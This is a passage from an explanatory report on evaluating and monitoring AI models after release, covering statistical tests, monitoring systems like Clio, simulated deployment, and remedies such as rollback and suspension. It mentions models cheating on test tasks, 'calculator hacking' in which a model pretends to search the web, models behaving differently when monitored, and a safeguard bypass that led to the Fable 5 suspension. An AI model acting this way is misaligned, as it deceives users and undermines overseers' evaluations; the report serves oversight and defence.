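Evaluators can also get misleading results if they misjudge a task's difficulty. METR calculates time horizons using how long each task takes a person, but it had measured this for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. From tasks with both measured and estimated times, METR concluded that 80 per cent of its estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time. The longest estimates are more likely to be too high than too low, which probably inflates the time horizons of the best models. One attempt to correct for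 this reduced those horizons by about 30 per cent, but METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60 per cent.

#### Saturation

A test becomes saturated when the best models score so highly that it no longer separates them. METR responded by enlarging its test from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubling the number that take a person at least eight hours. This reduced the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the best estimate. But even the enlarged test was soon nearly saturated, according to METR's (2026) progress report for February.

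Harder tasks let the test distinguish between models again, but scores on the new version are not directly comparable with scores on the old one, so evaluators should run some older models on both. METR tracks its results on a web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and keeps the figures from the two versions separate. It has also published its data and analysis code, so others can recalculate the results. Because its capacity is limited, METR sometimes measures a model long after release or not at all, so a gap in the series may have nothing to do with the model.

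#### Scoring and analysis

Evaluators can also change a model's score without running it again. To estimate a time horizon, METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures. If t is the time a task takes a person and h is the model's time horizon, METR's formula for the chance of success can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, p is one half. The number β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Until March 2026, METR's calculation contained a mistake that made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model succeeds at most of the shorter tasks, so a curve that is too shallow can fit those successes only by reaching 50 per cent at a longer task. Correcting the mistake reduced the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and had less effect on earlier ones. Comparing a recent model's uncorrected figure with a later model's corrected one would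 therefore underestimate the progress between them.

The choice of curve affects the estimate even when nobody has made a mistake. In one check, METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, and its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the edited results were strictly better. The occasional failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve, and without them it became steeper and fell to 50 per cent at a shorter task length. Reasonable alternative methods gave estimates for the model that differed by a factor of about 1.5.

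A scoring rule can matter even more. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differ in whether runs in which the model cheated are counted as failures, left out or counted as successes, and the estimates rise in that order. The highest, more than 270 hours, is roughly 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours. If capability doubled every four months, changing the scoring rule between two tests could therefore look like about 18 months of progress.

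Evaluators can guard against this by setting the rule before they see the results and keeping complete records of every run. If they later find a better rule, they can apply it to both old and new runs.

### Telling a change from chance

Scores vary by chance even when the test stays the same. One checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed one of AISI's simulated networks in 3 of 10 runs, and a newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10. With so few runs, chance could explain some or all of the difference.

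Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the two checkpoints were equally capable. There were 9 successes in 20 runs. If chance alone had divided them between the checkpoints, the probability that the older one got k of them would be

P(k) = C(10, k) · C(10, 9 − k) / C(20, 9)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Adding up the probabilities for k from 0 to 3 gives 0.185. An equally large difference in the other direction is just as likely, so the total, known as the p-value, is about 0.37. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if the p-value is below 0.05.

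This result does not show that the checkpoints are equally capable. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in the success rate runs from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about 60. Evaluators would need about 42 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise from 30 to 60 per cent. Only the newer checkpoint completed AISI's second network, which also suggests a real improvement.

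For a safety decision, evaluators can reverse the burden of proof and ask the developer to show that capability has not risen by more than, say, 15 points. The developer cannot show this for the newer Mythos checkpoint with these 20 runs, because they are consistent with a much larger rise. If evaluators instead assumed no change until testing detected one, a developer could avoid unwelcome findings by running small tests.

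A thousand runs on one simulated network would measure very precisely how often a model completes that network, but would provide little evidence about its performance on others. To account for differences between tasks, METR calculates its intervals by randomly resampling groups of similar tasks, then tasks within each group, and then attempts at each task.

#### Paired tasks

Evaluators can often get more from the same number of runs by giving both versions the same tasks and comparing them task by task. Suppose that an old checkpoint solves 50 of 100 tasks and a new one solves 58. If the two had faced separate random sets of tasks, the p-value would be about 0.26. But suppose they faced the same 100 tasks, and the new checkpoint solved 10 that the old one failed and failed 2 that the old one solved. Only these 12 tasks show a difference. If the checkpoints were equally good, each of the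 12 would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 is

2 × (1 + 12 + 66) / 2^12 ≈ 0.04

The same eight-point rise is now significant because pairing removes most of the variation from differences in task difficulty. Pairing would help much less if the checkpoints succeeded and failed on largely different tasks.

METR calculates the confidence interval for each model separately. Checking whether two of these intervals overlap makes poor use of the data, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises both models' scores. A better method is to resample the tasks for both models together and calculate the ratio of their time horizons each time.

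#### Frozen baselines

Evaluators can also keep a frozen baseline, an unchanged copy of an earlier system that they run alongside the current one. Suppose the March version of the coding model completes 2 of the 20 attacks in March but 5 in September. Its weights and scaffold are the same, so the difference must come from chance or from a change in the test, such as a software update that made the mock network easier to break into. If the frozen version's score stays the same while the current version's rises, the product has probably changed.

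Evaluators should compare each new score with that of the version that passed the release gate. If they compare each month's score only with the previous month's, they may miss a slow rise. A monthly increase of two percentage points in a success rate will seldom be statistically significant, but it adds up to 24 points over a year. Outside evaluators can keep this baseline for a hosted model only if the developer continues to run the old version for them.

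### Repeated tests and false alarms

Evaluators who test often enough will eventually find a significant change even if nothing has happened. At the 5 per cent level, a single test of an unchanged model has a 95 per cent chance of giving no false alarm. For 12 independent monthly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 0.46

If the developer tests five kinds of danger each month, it runs 60 tests a year, and the chance rises to 95 per cent.

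The simplest correction, named after Carlo Bonferroni, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 12 tests, each needs a p-value below about 0.004 instead of 0.05, which keeps the chance of a false alarm over the year below 5 per cent. But this makes real changes harder to detect. To have the same 80 per cent chance of noticing a rise from 30 to 60 per cent, evaluators would need about 74 runs of each version instead of 42. They also have to know in advance how many tests they will run, which is difficult if outside events can trigger extra ones.

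Sequential methods avoid that problem because they allow evaluators to add results and check them as often as they like. Suppose that the coding model's evaluators want an alarm if its success rate rises above 10 per cent. They start with a running score of 1, multiply it by 3 each time the model completes an attack, and multiply it by 7/9 each time it fails. Each factor is the probability of that outcome at a success rate of 30 per cent divided by its probability at 10 per cent, which gives 0.3/0.1 = 3 for a success and 0.7/0.9 = 7/9 for a failure. The evaluators raise the alarm if the score reaches 20. If the true rate is 10 per cent or lower, the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the evaluators continue. This guarantee holds if the runs are independent and the evaluators choose the factors beforehand.

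If they start counting in May, when the model completes 6 of 20 attacks with its new browser, the running score becomes

3^6 × (7/9)^14 ≈ 21.6

This is just enough for an alarm. Five successes would give a score of only 5.6, although a single test at the 5 per cent level would already count that result as significant. Evaluators who want to be able to check at any time therefore need stronger evidence at each check.

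A developer may prefer to accept more false alarms if a missed danger would be worse. It can respond to an alarm by running a second, larger test before restricting the product. If both tests are independent and use the 5 per cent level, an unchanged model has a 0.25 per cent chance of failing both in a given month, or about 3 per cent over a year. But requiring a second failure also makes a real change easier to miss. If each test would catch it 80 per cent of the time, both will catch it only 64 per cent of the time, so the second test has to be considerably larger than the first.

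## Monitoring real use

The coding model's developer has to study what customers do to find out that they have begun to let the model manage live servers. It could rerun its 20 simulated attacks every month and never learn this.

### Three kinds of information

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of information about a released model.

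| Kind | What it might show about the coding model | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Model integration and usage | Suppliers of hospital software have built it into their products | The company that hosts the model |
| Application usage | Hospital staff let it restart servers without checking its commands | The company that runs the application |
| Impacts and incidents | A restart took a hospital's booking system offline | The hospital, its patients or the press |

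Sometimes one company has much of this information. OpenAI, for example, develops and hosts the models in ChatGPT and runs the application. In other cases, several companies each have part of it. Mistral developed Mistral Large, but Microsoft hosts it. Duolingo built a language-learning product on OpenAI's GPT-4. The host of a model processes the requests, but customers often expect the host not to look at them.

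Stein and his co-authors argue that the three kinds are most useful when someone connects them. The hospital knows that its booking system failed but may not know why, and the log shows a restart but not the damage it did. Integration data could then show how many other customers have the same arrangement. They compare this with the US Food and Drug Administration, which links a drug's effects across the population to individual doctors' observations and can add a warning or take the drug off the market. Their paper proposes such a system to governments but does not test whether it would work for AI. They describe monitoring in other industries as at least partly effective, and more so when tied to follow-up action.

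### What organisations try to monitor

In March 2026, CAISI published a survey of the field, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4). Rao, Keller and colleagues began with 23 papers and drafted a set of categories, partly with the help of three language models. They then held three online workshops in April and May 2025 and expanded the reading to 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme. The document gives a total of more than 250 participants, but its figures for the three workshops (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216.

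They arrived at six categories of monitoring, each with its own difficulties.

| Category | What it checks | A difficulty the survey found |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Correct answers for comparison are often late, expensive or unavailable |
| Operational | Whether the service stays reliable | Logs are scattered across many computers |
| Human factors | How people and the system affect each other | Little research covers how users change their behaviour |
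| Security | Attacks and misuse | A model may behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Many organisations do not track breaches of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people and society | Harm spread over thousands of people may not show up in any single incident |

Some gaps affect all six. Organisations lack trusted standards for monitoring methods, share little information, and often cannot see how the models they depend on work. One participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Others did not know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Participants also worried about the "streetlight effect", the habit of looking where data are easy to get.

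The workshops put more weight on human factors than the literature did, which Rao and colleagues say may mean researchers have neglected the subject. Their document catalogues what practitioners found difficult in 2025, but it does not measure how common each difficulty is or show which methods work.

### Recording and sampling

Monitoring of a hosted model is only partly continuous. A developer can run an automatic check that needs little compute on every use, but can examine only a small part of that use closely.

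For the coding model, a useful record would include the customer's request, the model's answer, each command it ran and what the command returned. The developer would also need to record which checkpoint, scaffold and tools were in use. Otherwise, it could not tell whether a fault came from the browser added in May or the new weights introduced in July.

The developer must then choose which records to study. A random sample gives a fair picture of common behaviour but contains few rare failures. Records with complaints or automatic warnings contain more failures, but they make the model look worse than it is. A developer can combine the two and correct for the difference. For example, it might read one in 10 of the uses that triggered a warning and one in 100,000 of the rest. Each harmful use it finds then counts as 10 in the first group and as 100,000 in the second. The estimate is right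 on average, but finding just one more harmful use without a warning would raise it by 100,000.

Developers also use software to choose which conversations to read. OpenAI describes a system called LASER that combines logistic classifiers, a simple kind of statistical model, with reasoning models to select the conversations most worth evaluating. Automatic selection saves work, but Vadlamani and colleagues note that it adds another source of error to the results.

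### One harmful use in a million

A classifier sorts conversations into categories, such as harmful and harmless. Even a very accurate one produces mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose that people use the coding model 100 million times a day and that one use in a million is harmful, which makes 100 harmful uses. The classifier catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest:

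Correct flags: 100 × 0.99 = 99

False flags: 99,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000

Only about one flag in a thousand is correct. In general, if p is the share of uses that are harmful, s the share of harmful uses that the classifier catches and f the share of harmless uses that it wrongly flags, the share of correct flags is

p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

When harm is this rare, reducing the false-flag rate f helps far more than raising the detection rate s. Catching every harmful use would add only one correct flag a day, while cutting f to a tenth would remove 90,000 false flags a day. For half of the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless use in a million.

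If the developer suspended a customer after every flag, it would punish about a thousand harmless uses for each harmful one. Having people read all the flagged conversations would be fairer, but at five minutes each it would take more than 8,000 hours a day.

A developer can reduce this work by having a slower and more capable model review the flagged conversations before people do. Suppose this model correctly marks 95 per cent of the harmful conversations as harmful and wrongly marks 1 per cent of the harmless ones as harmful.

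| Group | Harmful uses | Harmless uses | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All uses in a day | 100 | 99,999,900 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 99 | About 100,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Confirmed by the reviewing model | 94 | About 1,000 | About 1 in 12 |

People would now have about 1,100 conversations to read, which would take roughly 90 hours, or a day's work for a dozen reviewers. But the number of harmful uses missed each day would rise from one to about six.

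The improvement depends on the two models making different mistakes. If both tend to mistake legitimate security work for an attack, the reviewing model might wrongly confirm 20 per cent of the false flags instead of 1 per cent. Reviewers would then face about 20,000 conversations a day, and only one in 214 would be harmful. It would help to give the reviewing model evidence the classifier lacked, such as what the customer's commands went on to do.

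The figure of 99 per cent is hard to check in real use. About one in 100 million of the conversations that the classifier did not flag is harmful, so people could read thousands a day for years without finding a harmful one. Developers therefore have to estimate the catch rate from examples they already know to be harmful, which may differ from those they have not found.

### Patterns across many conversations

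Some misuse is visible only across many conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to find such patterns without people reading the conversations.

Clio first uses a language model to extract a few attributes of each conversation, such as its topic. It converts the topic descriptions into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, and groups conversations whose embeddings are close. A model then writes a title and summary for each group and arranges the groups in a hierarchy that analysts can explore. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

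Four measures protect privacy along the way:

- The model leaves private details out of its description of each conversation.
- Clio discards clusters that contain too few conversations or accounts.
- The model that summarises the clusters also has to leave out private details.
- Another check by a model removes any cluster whose summary still contains them.

Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. Clio recovered the distribution of topics with 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. In a privacy check based on 5,000 real conversations, no cluster that reached the analysts contained private information.

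In one cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, so checking them one at a time with a classifier would have given no reason to flag them. Staff investigated, found that the accounts were working together to abuse the service, and removed them. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. It expected to have missed some risks, so it also ran Clio after the release and used the results to adjust its safeguards.

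Clio can also reveal classifiers' mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared each cluster's average rating with how often Anthropic's classifiers had flagged it. The two mostly agreed (correlation 0.71). But the classifiers often flagged harmless conversations about CVs, security-related programming and statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and they flagged only 31 per cent of conversations in a cluster of role-play on sensitive themes. For a coding model, false alarms about security questions would affect some of its most ordinary customers. The comparison treats the Claude model's ratings as correct, so it would not reveal mistakes that the model and the classifiers share.

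Anthropic does not act against accounts based on Clio's clusters alone. A small number of authorised staff review suspicious clusters and can read flagged conversations. This human review is necessary because Clio cannot establish what a user intended. Clio also cannot prove that a kind of misuse is absent, and it is of little use for finding a single extreme case.

### How a finding becomes a test

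Users' reactions can point to failures that no classifier was built to detect. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how reasoning models can use those reactions to find and diagnose misbehaviour. If a customer of the coding model replies "I never asked you to delete that", that is a reason to check what the model had just done. This works less well for failures that users do not notice or do not mind, such as flattery.

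Once people have confirmed a failure, the developer can turn it into a test by removing identifying details, keeping the conversation up to the point where the model went wrong, and writing a rule for judging the next answer. The developer can then run the test on each new checkpoint. OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled badly. The benchmarks measure whether a new model does better on known problems, but OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average use. A model that fails 10 per cent of these cases may fail far less often with ordinary customers.

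*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a method OpenAI developed to estimate how often a model will fail in ordinary use. The researchers take a representative sample of conversations, cut each one off after one of the user's messages, and have the unreleased model write the next answer. An automated audit searches the answers for new kinds of misbehaviour, and other models count the known kinds. After release, the researchers apply the same measurements to real conversations and compare the results with their estimates.

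OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Its median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. In 13 cases where the rate of prohibited content had changed by at least half, simulating deployment correctly predicted the direction of the change 12 times. OpenAI's existing tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, did so 7 times.

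The method did less well against the very simple forecast that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate than that forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where behaviour had changed substantially. The researchers finalised their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes, but the forecasts used a version of the method that they had changed after the model's release.

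The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, which better engineering might remove. In a retrospective test, the audit detected calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, where it first appeared. This was the only significant new misbehaviour the researchers knew of in the ChatGPT conversations from that period, so the result is little guide to how many other kinds the audit would catch.

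Testing an agent this way is harder because its actions can change other systems. The researchers used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff and had a language model simulate the tools' responses, so the unreleased model could not damage real systems. At first, a judging model mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, when the simulating model could also consult the original session, a matching copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services. The coding model's developer could similarly test the July checkpoint on sessions from June before any customer used it.

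Models are also less likely to recognise realistic conversations as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 per cent of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real ones and nearly all traditional tests. But in OpenAI's experiments the method could not measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. It also relies on past conversations, so those from before May would be of little use in predicting how customers would use the coding model's new browser.

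Researchers outside the company can try the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent private data.

### What monitoring misses

Developers know least about how people use models with open weights. A cloud company that hosts such a model processes the requests, but people can also run the model on their own computers, where neither a host nor the developer sees what they do.

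Developers cannot monitor all use of hosted models either. Some customers have agreements under which the developer does not keep their data, and Anthropic excludes certain trusted organisations with such agreements from Clio. The developer might still check these customers' requests automatically as they arrive, but it cannot search them a month later for a newly discovered problem. OpenAI's main simulation study also left out business accounts, API traffic, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so its results apply mainly to people who chat with the model. The results are less reliable for companies that build the model into their own software, such as the coding model's customers who let it manage servers.

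Many harms become visible only after a conversation ends. A log may show that a coding model wrote a program and a customer thanked it, but not that the program later corrupted a hospital's records. To learn of such harms, a company needs incident reports, surveys or investigations. Incident reports are also incomplete, because people may not know where to report a problem or may find it too much trouble. Workshop participants said that current monitoring depends heavily on which incidents make the news, and that the people who answer pop-up surveys are mostly dissatisfied users. Laws such as the EU's AI Act require some reports, but a company can report only the harms it has learned about.

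Logs also contain no evidence of a capability that nobody has tried to use. If a year passes without a recorded attack, the coding model may be unable to carry one out, or nobody may have tried, and only a test can show which.

### Privacy

People give AI models confidential business documents and details of their health and relationships. Many would object to a company studying those conversations, even for safety. Removing names does not always protect privacy. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that the times and details of an AI agent's actions could help someone identify its user. A summary that identifies no individual can still reveal something sensitive about a small community. A company or government could also use a tool for finding misuse to watch people.

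Anthropic's researchers reply that Clio shows analysts general patterns so that they don't have to read the conversations, and that the company limits who can use it, what data it collects and how long it keeps them. They also argue that similar tools already exist, and that the public benefits from learning how people use AI. But they acknowledge that Clio offers no formal guarantee of privacy and that its protections could fail together. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from summaries like Clio's, likewise describes Clio as a system that "attempts to protect privacy".

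These replies are more convincing for research on general use than for enforcement. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it switches off two of the four protections, the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. If one conversation in a million is harmful, a sample of a million will contain about one, and a rule that discards clusters of fewer than 50 conversations could easily hide it. A company also has to identify an account before it can suspend it. Privacy in enforcement therefore depends mainly on who may see the results and under what conditions.

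Monitoring does not always require reading conversations. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments could ask companies for totals, such as how much each industry uses a model or how often applications give it a web browser. The coding model's developer might have seen from these figures that hospitals were coming to depend on it, but companies may not want competitors to see such data.

Another answer is to ask for consent. OpenAI's main simulation study used only conversations from people who allow the company to use their data to improve its models, and the volunteers who contributed conversations to WildChat agreed to have them published. This gives users a choice, but those who refuse may use AI differently from those who agree. For example, people planning a crime or asking about an illness have a reason to refuse.

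## Acting on problems found after release

In June, the coding model's developer learns that hospital staff let the model restart servers without checking its commands. The developer could train the model to ask first, take away its access to servers, or withdraw the product. These remedies differ in how fast they work and which customers they hurt.

### Remedies for a hosted model

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) found very little public work on what a developer should do when a released model turns out to be dangerous. Their paper, *Deployment corrections*, is an early and detailed guide to such decisions. It sorts the possible restrictions into five classes: who may use the model, how often, with which features, for what purposes, and whether anyone may use it at all.

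The table compares six remedies. The speeds are rough estimates for a developer that has prepared in advance.

| Remedy | Speed | Side effects | Customers who depend on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard patch | Days or weeks, to train and test a new filter | Blocks more harmless requests | Most keep working, with some interruptions |
| Removing a tool | Minutes or hours | Stops useful as well as dangerous work | Products that need the tool break |
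| Limits on users | Minutes for one account, longer for checks on everyone | Cuts off some honest users; banned ones may open new accounts | Approved customers keep their access |
| Rollback to an earlier checkpoint | Hours or days, if the old version is ready to run | Brings back old faults | Software tuned to the newer version may misbehave |
| Suspension | Hours | Stops all use, good and bad | Everyone needs a substitute at once |
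| Retirement | Months if planned, hours in an emergency | Ends the model's use for good | Everyone has to move to another model |

Developers can combine different responses to a problem. O'Brien and his co-authors distinguish containment, which stops a problem from spreading, from remediation, which removes its cause. The coding model's developer could cut off the model's server access the same day, then spend several weeks training it to ask before a restart and testing whether the training has caused new faults.

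Rolling back GPT-4o in April 2025 worked because the update had introduced the fault. Rollback helps much less against a new scaffold or a new way around safeguards, which may also work on the previous version. A developer that cannot tell which versions share a fault may have to withdraw several.

Even a modest restriction can break customers' software. If a developer reduces how much text a model can take in at once, prompts over the new limit fail. An allowlist keeps the service running only for approved customers, such as hospitals and emergency services, but it can fail. In one scenario in *Deployment corrections*, a company decides against an allowlist because attackers could break into the approved accounts.

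### Preparing for a withdrawal

Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a science model, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that few customers could have come to depend on either in that time. They expect companies to become less willing to withdraw models once many other products rely on them, and warn that in some industries a sudden shutdown could lead to deaths.

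They therefore recommend that developers and customers agree on fallbacks in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software or human operators. Contracts should allow the developer to restrict the model in an emergency, because a developer that had guaranteed uninterrupted service would be under pressure to restore a dangerous product too soon. The developer should also decide beforehand who may order a shutdown. In another of their scenarios, the head of the night shift shuts a model down at five in the morning without waiting for the chief executive to wake up.

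A company that withdraws a model may lose customers to a less careful competitor. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers could pool some of the losses from a withdrawal, as shipowners do through mutual insurance. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Anthropic 50 per cent for its incident procedures, partly because its policy promised to develop such procedures but did not describe existing ones.

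Later proposals bring in other organisations. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) suggests that computing companies could suspend the hardware a runaway model needs, and that developers could call on outside experts they have vetted in advance. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) matches the response to the severity of the incident, from closer monitoring to shutting down power supplies in the most extreme case. For critical infrastructure, *SoK* (2026) adds that responders need to preserve evidence and keep the service running, manually if necessary. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still describes current practice as "fragmented and sometimes improvised", and calls for tested playbooks, joint exercises and tools that automatically return a system to a safe checkpoint.

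### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while only a few trusted partners could use Mythos 5 for defensive cyber security. On 12 June, the company received a US government order, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

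The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model and threatened criminal and civil penalties, News Times (2026) reported, citing a copy seen by Bloomberg News. It applied even to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

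The letter did not explain the government's concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The company objected to the recall of a widely used product over one narrow bypass.

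Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and outsiders wanted to see the government's evidence. On 18 June, four members of Congress wrote to Lutnick asking for the technical evaluations behind the order, the criteria for restoring access and the name of whoever would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

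On 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5 (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks" they now presented (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, after 19 days.

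The order had applied "until further notice", and Anthropic gives the clearest account of what changed in the meantime. The company trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases and passed blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. But the classifier also blocked more coding requests that were harmless. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing for joint research. It describes these as commitments, some of which continue earlier work, rather than formal conditions for the models' return.

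Customers had no warning. In *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*, Vercel told software developers who used the model through its service that it did not know "if or when" access would return. They could still use Anthropic's other models, which were enough for those whose work did not need Fable 5's extra ability.

Anthropic, the US and British governments and outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, yet this bypass led to a worldwide suspension within three days of launch. If Anthropic's account is right, a patch would have been enough, and customers could have kept using the model while the company prepared it. If the government had reason to fear a broader weakness, the quick suspension is easier to defend, but a filter aimed mainly at one technique would then be weak evidence that the danger had passed.

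Together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for such findings. It would score a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. If developers and governments had agreed on a scale beforehand, it could have helped them decide whether a patch was sufficient.

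### Why open weights leave so few remedies

O'Brien and colleagues excluded open models from their guide because developers largely cannot enforce restrictions on them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI could withdraw its update to GPT-4o but not gpt-oss-120b, an open model that people download more than 3 million times a month.

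A developer's filters, tool restrictions and account bans do not restrain people who run an open model themselves. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make people adopt it. Later fine-tuning may also undo the correction. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading methods for making models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge.

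Other companies can still limit access to a released model. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove it, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a significant barrier to many casual misusers. Cloud companies can refuse to run it, which matters most for the largest models because they need a lot of expensive hardware. Neither measure stops people who already have a copy and can run it on their own computers.

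Evaluation after release can therefore do little to help withdraw an open model, but it can help people defend themselves. Suppose the coding model had open weights, and a test in August showed that it could find serious flaws in widely used software when given a new scaffold. The companies that maintain the software could run the model on their own code and fix the flaws it found. Evaluators would have to be careful, because attackers could also learn from a public warning what the model can do. O'Brien and colleagues point to coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a cyber security practice in which researchers tell the affected companies first and give them time to prepare.

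Evaluators also need to find out which other models share the problem. Casper and colleagues describe methods that compare two models' weights to tell whether one descends from the other. Mapping a site the size of Hugging Face this way would take millions of comparisons, and current methods struggle with models made by merging several others.

If a test shows that people can easily restore a dangerous ability, the developer can remove the relevant material from the next model's training data. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences, though it doesn't stop a user from giving the model the missing information later. They also recommend stricter capability limits for open models than for hosted ones, and periodic reviews of whether small increases in risk across several releases have added up to a large one.

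### What a gate and monitoring are each worth

A simple calculation shows how the value of each arrangement depends on whether the developer can undo the harm. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that a new model has a serious flaw with probability p = 0.1, and that a release gate catches a share g = 0.8 of such flaws. An uncaught flaw costs c = 1 unit a day until someone detects it, after d days, and corrects it, which takes r = 5 more. Detection takes 20 days with monitoring and 200 without. If L is any loss that happens immediately on release, the expected loss is

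p · (1 − g) · (L + c · (d + r))

Without a gate, g is 0. The table gives the results for no immediate loss and for an immediate, irreversible loss of 1,000 units.

| Arrangement | Chance of releasing a flaw | Days until correction | Expected loss, L = 0 | Expected loss, L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 205 | 20.5 | 120.5 |
| Gate alone | 0.02 | 205 | 4.1 | 24.1 |
| Monitoring alone | 0.1 | 25 | 2.5 | 102.5 |
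| Both | 0.02 | 25 | 0.5 | 20.5 |

When harm builds up slowly and the developer can stop it, monitoring alone does better than the pre-release gate alone, and using both does far better than using either. The gate would have to catch about 88 per cent of flaws to match monitoring. With an immediate loss of 1,000 units, adding the gate to monitoring saves 82 units, whereas adding monitoring to the gate saves only 3.6. The gate alone does better than monitoring alone once the immediate loss exceeds 20 units.

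An open model may cause no immediate loss, but its developer can never correct every copy. If people use flawed copies for 1,000 days, the expected loss is 100 without a gate and 20 with one, and detection alone changes neither figure. If a warning on day 20 helps defenders halve the daily damage from then on, the losses fall to 51 and 10.2, so the warning helps, but the gate still saves more.

The calculation leaves out the cost of testing, the benefits users lose while they wait, and the damage a correction causes, which for Fable 5 included 19 days without the product. It also assumes that flaws the gate misses are as easy to detect in use as any others. If those flaws take 100 days to find, the loss rises from 0.5 to 2.1 when both arrangements are used and there is no immediate loss.

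### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer first gives a model to a small group, studies what happens, and decides whether to admit more people. Each step can have its own condition for expanding access. The coding model's developer might start with 1 per cent of its customers for 30 days, and expand to 10 per cent only if it finds no serious failure.

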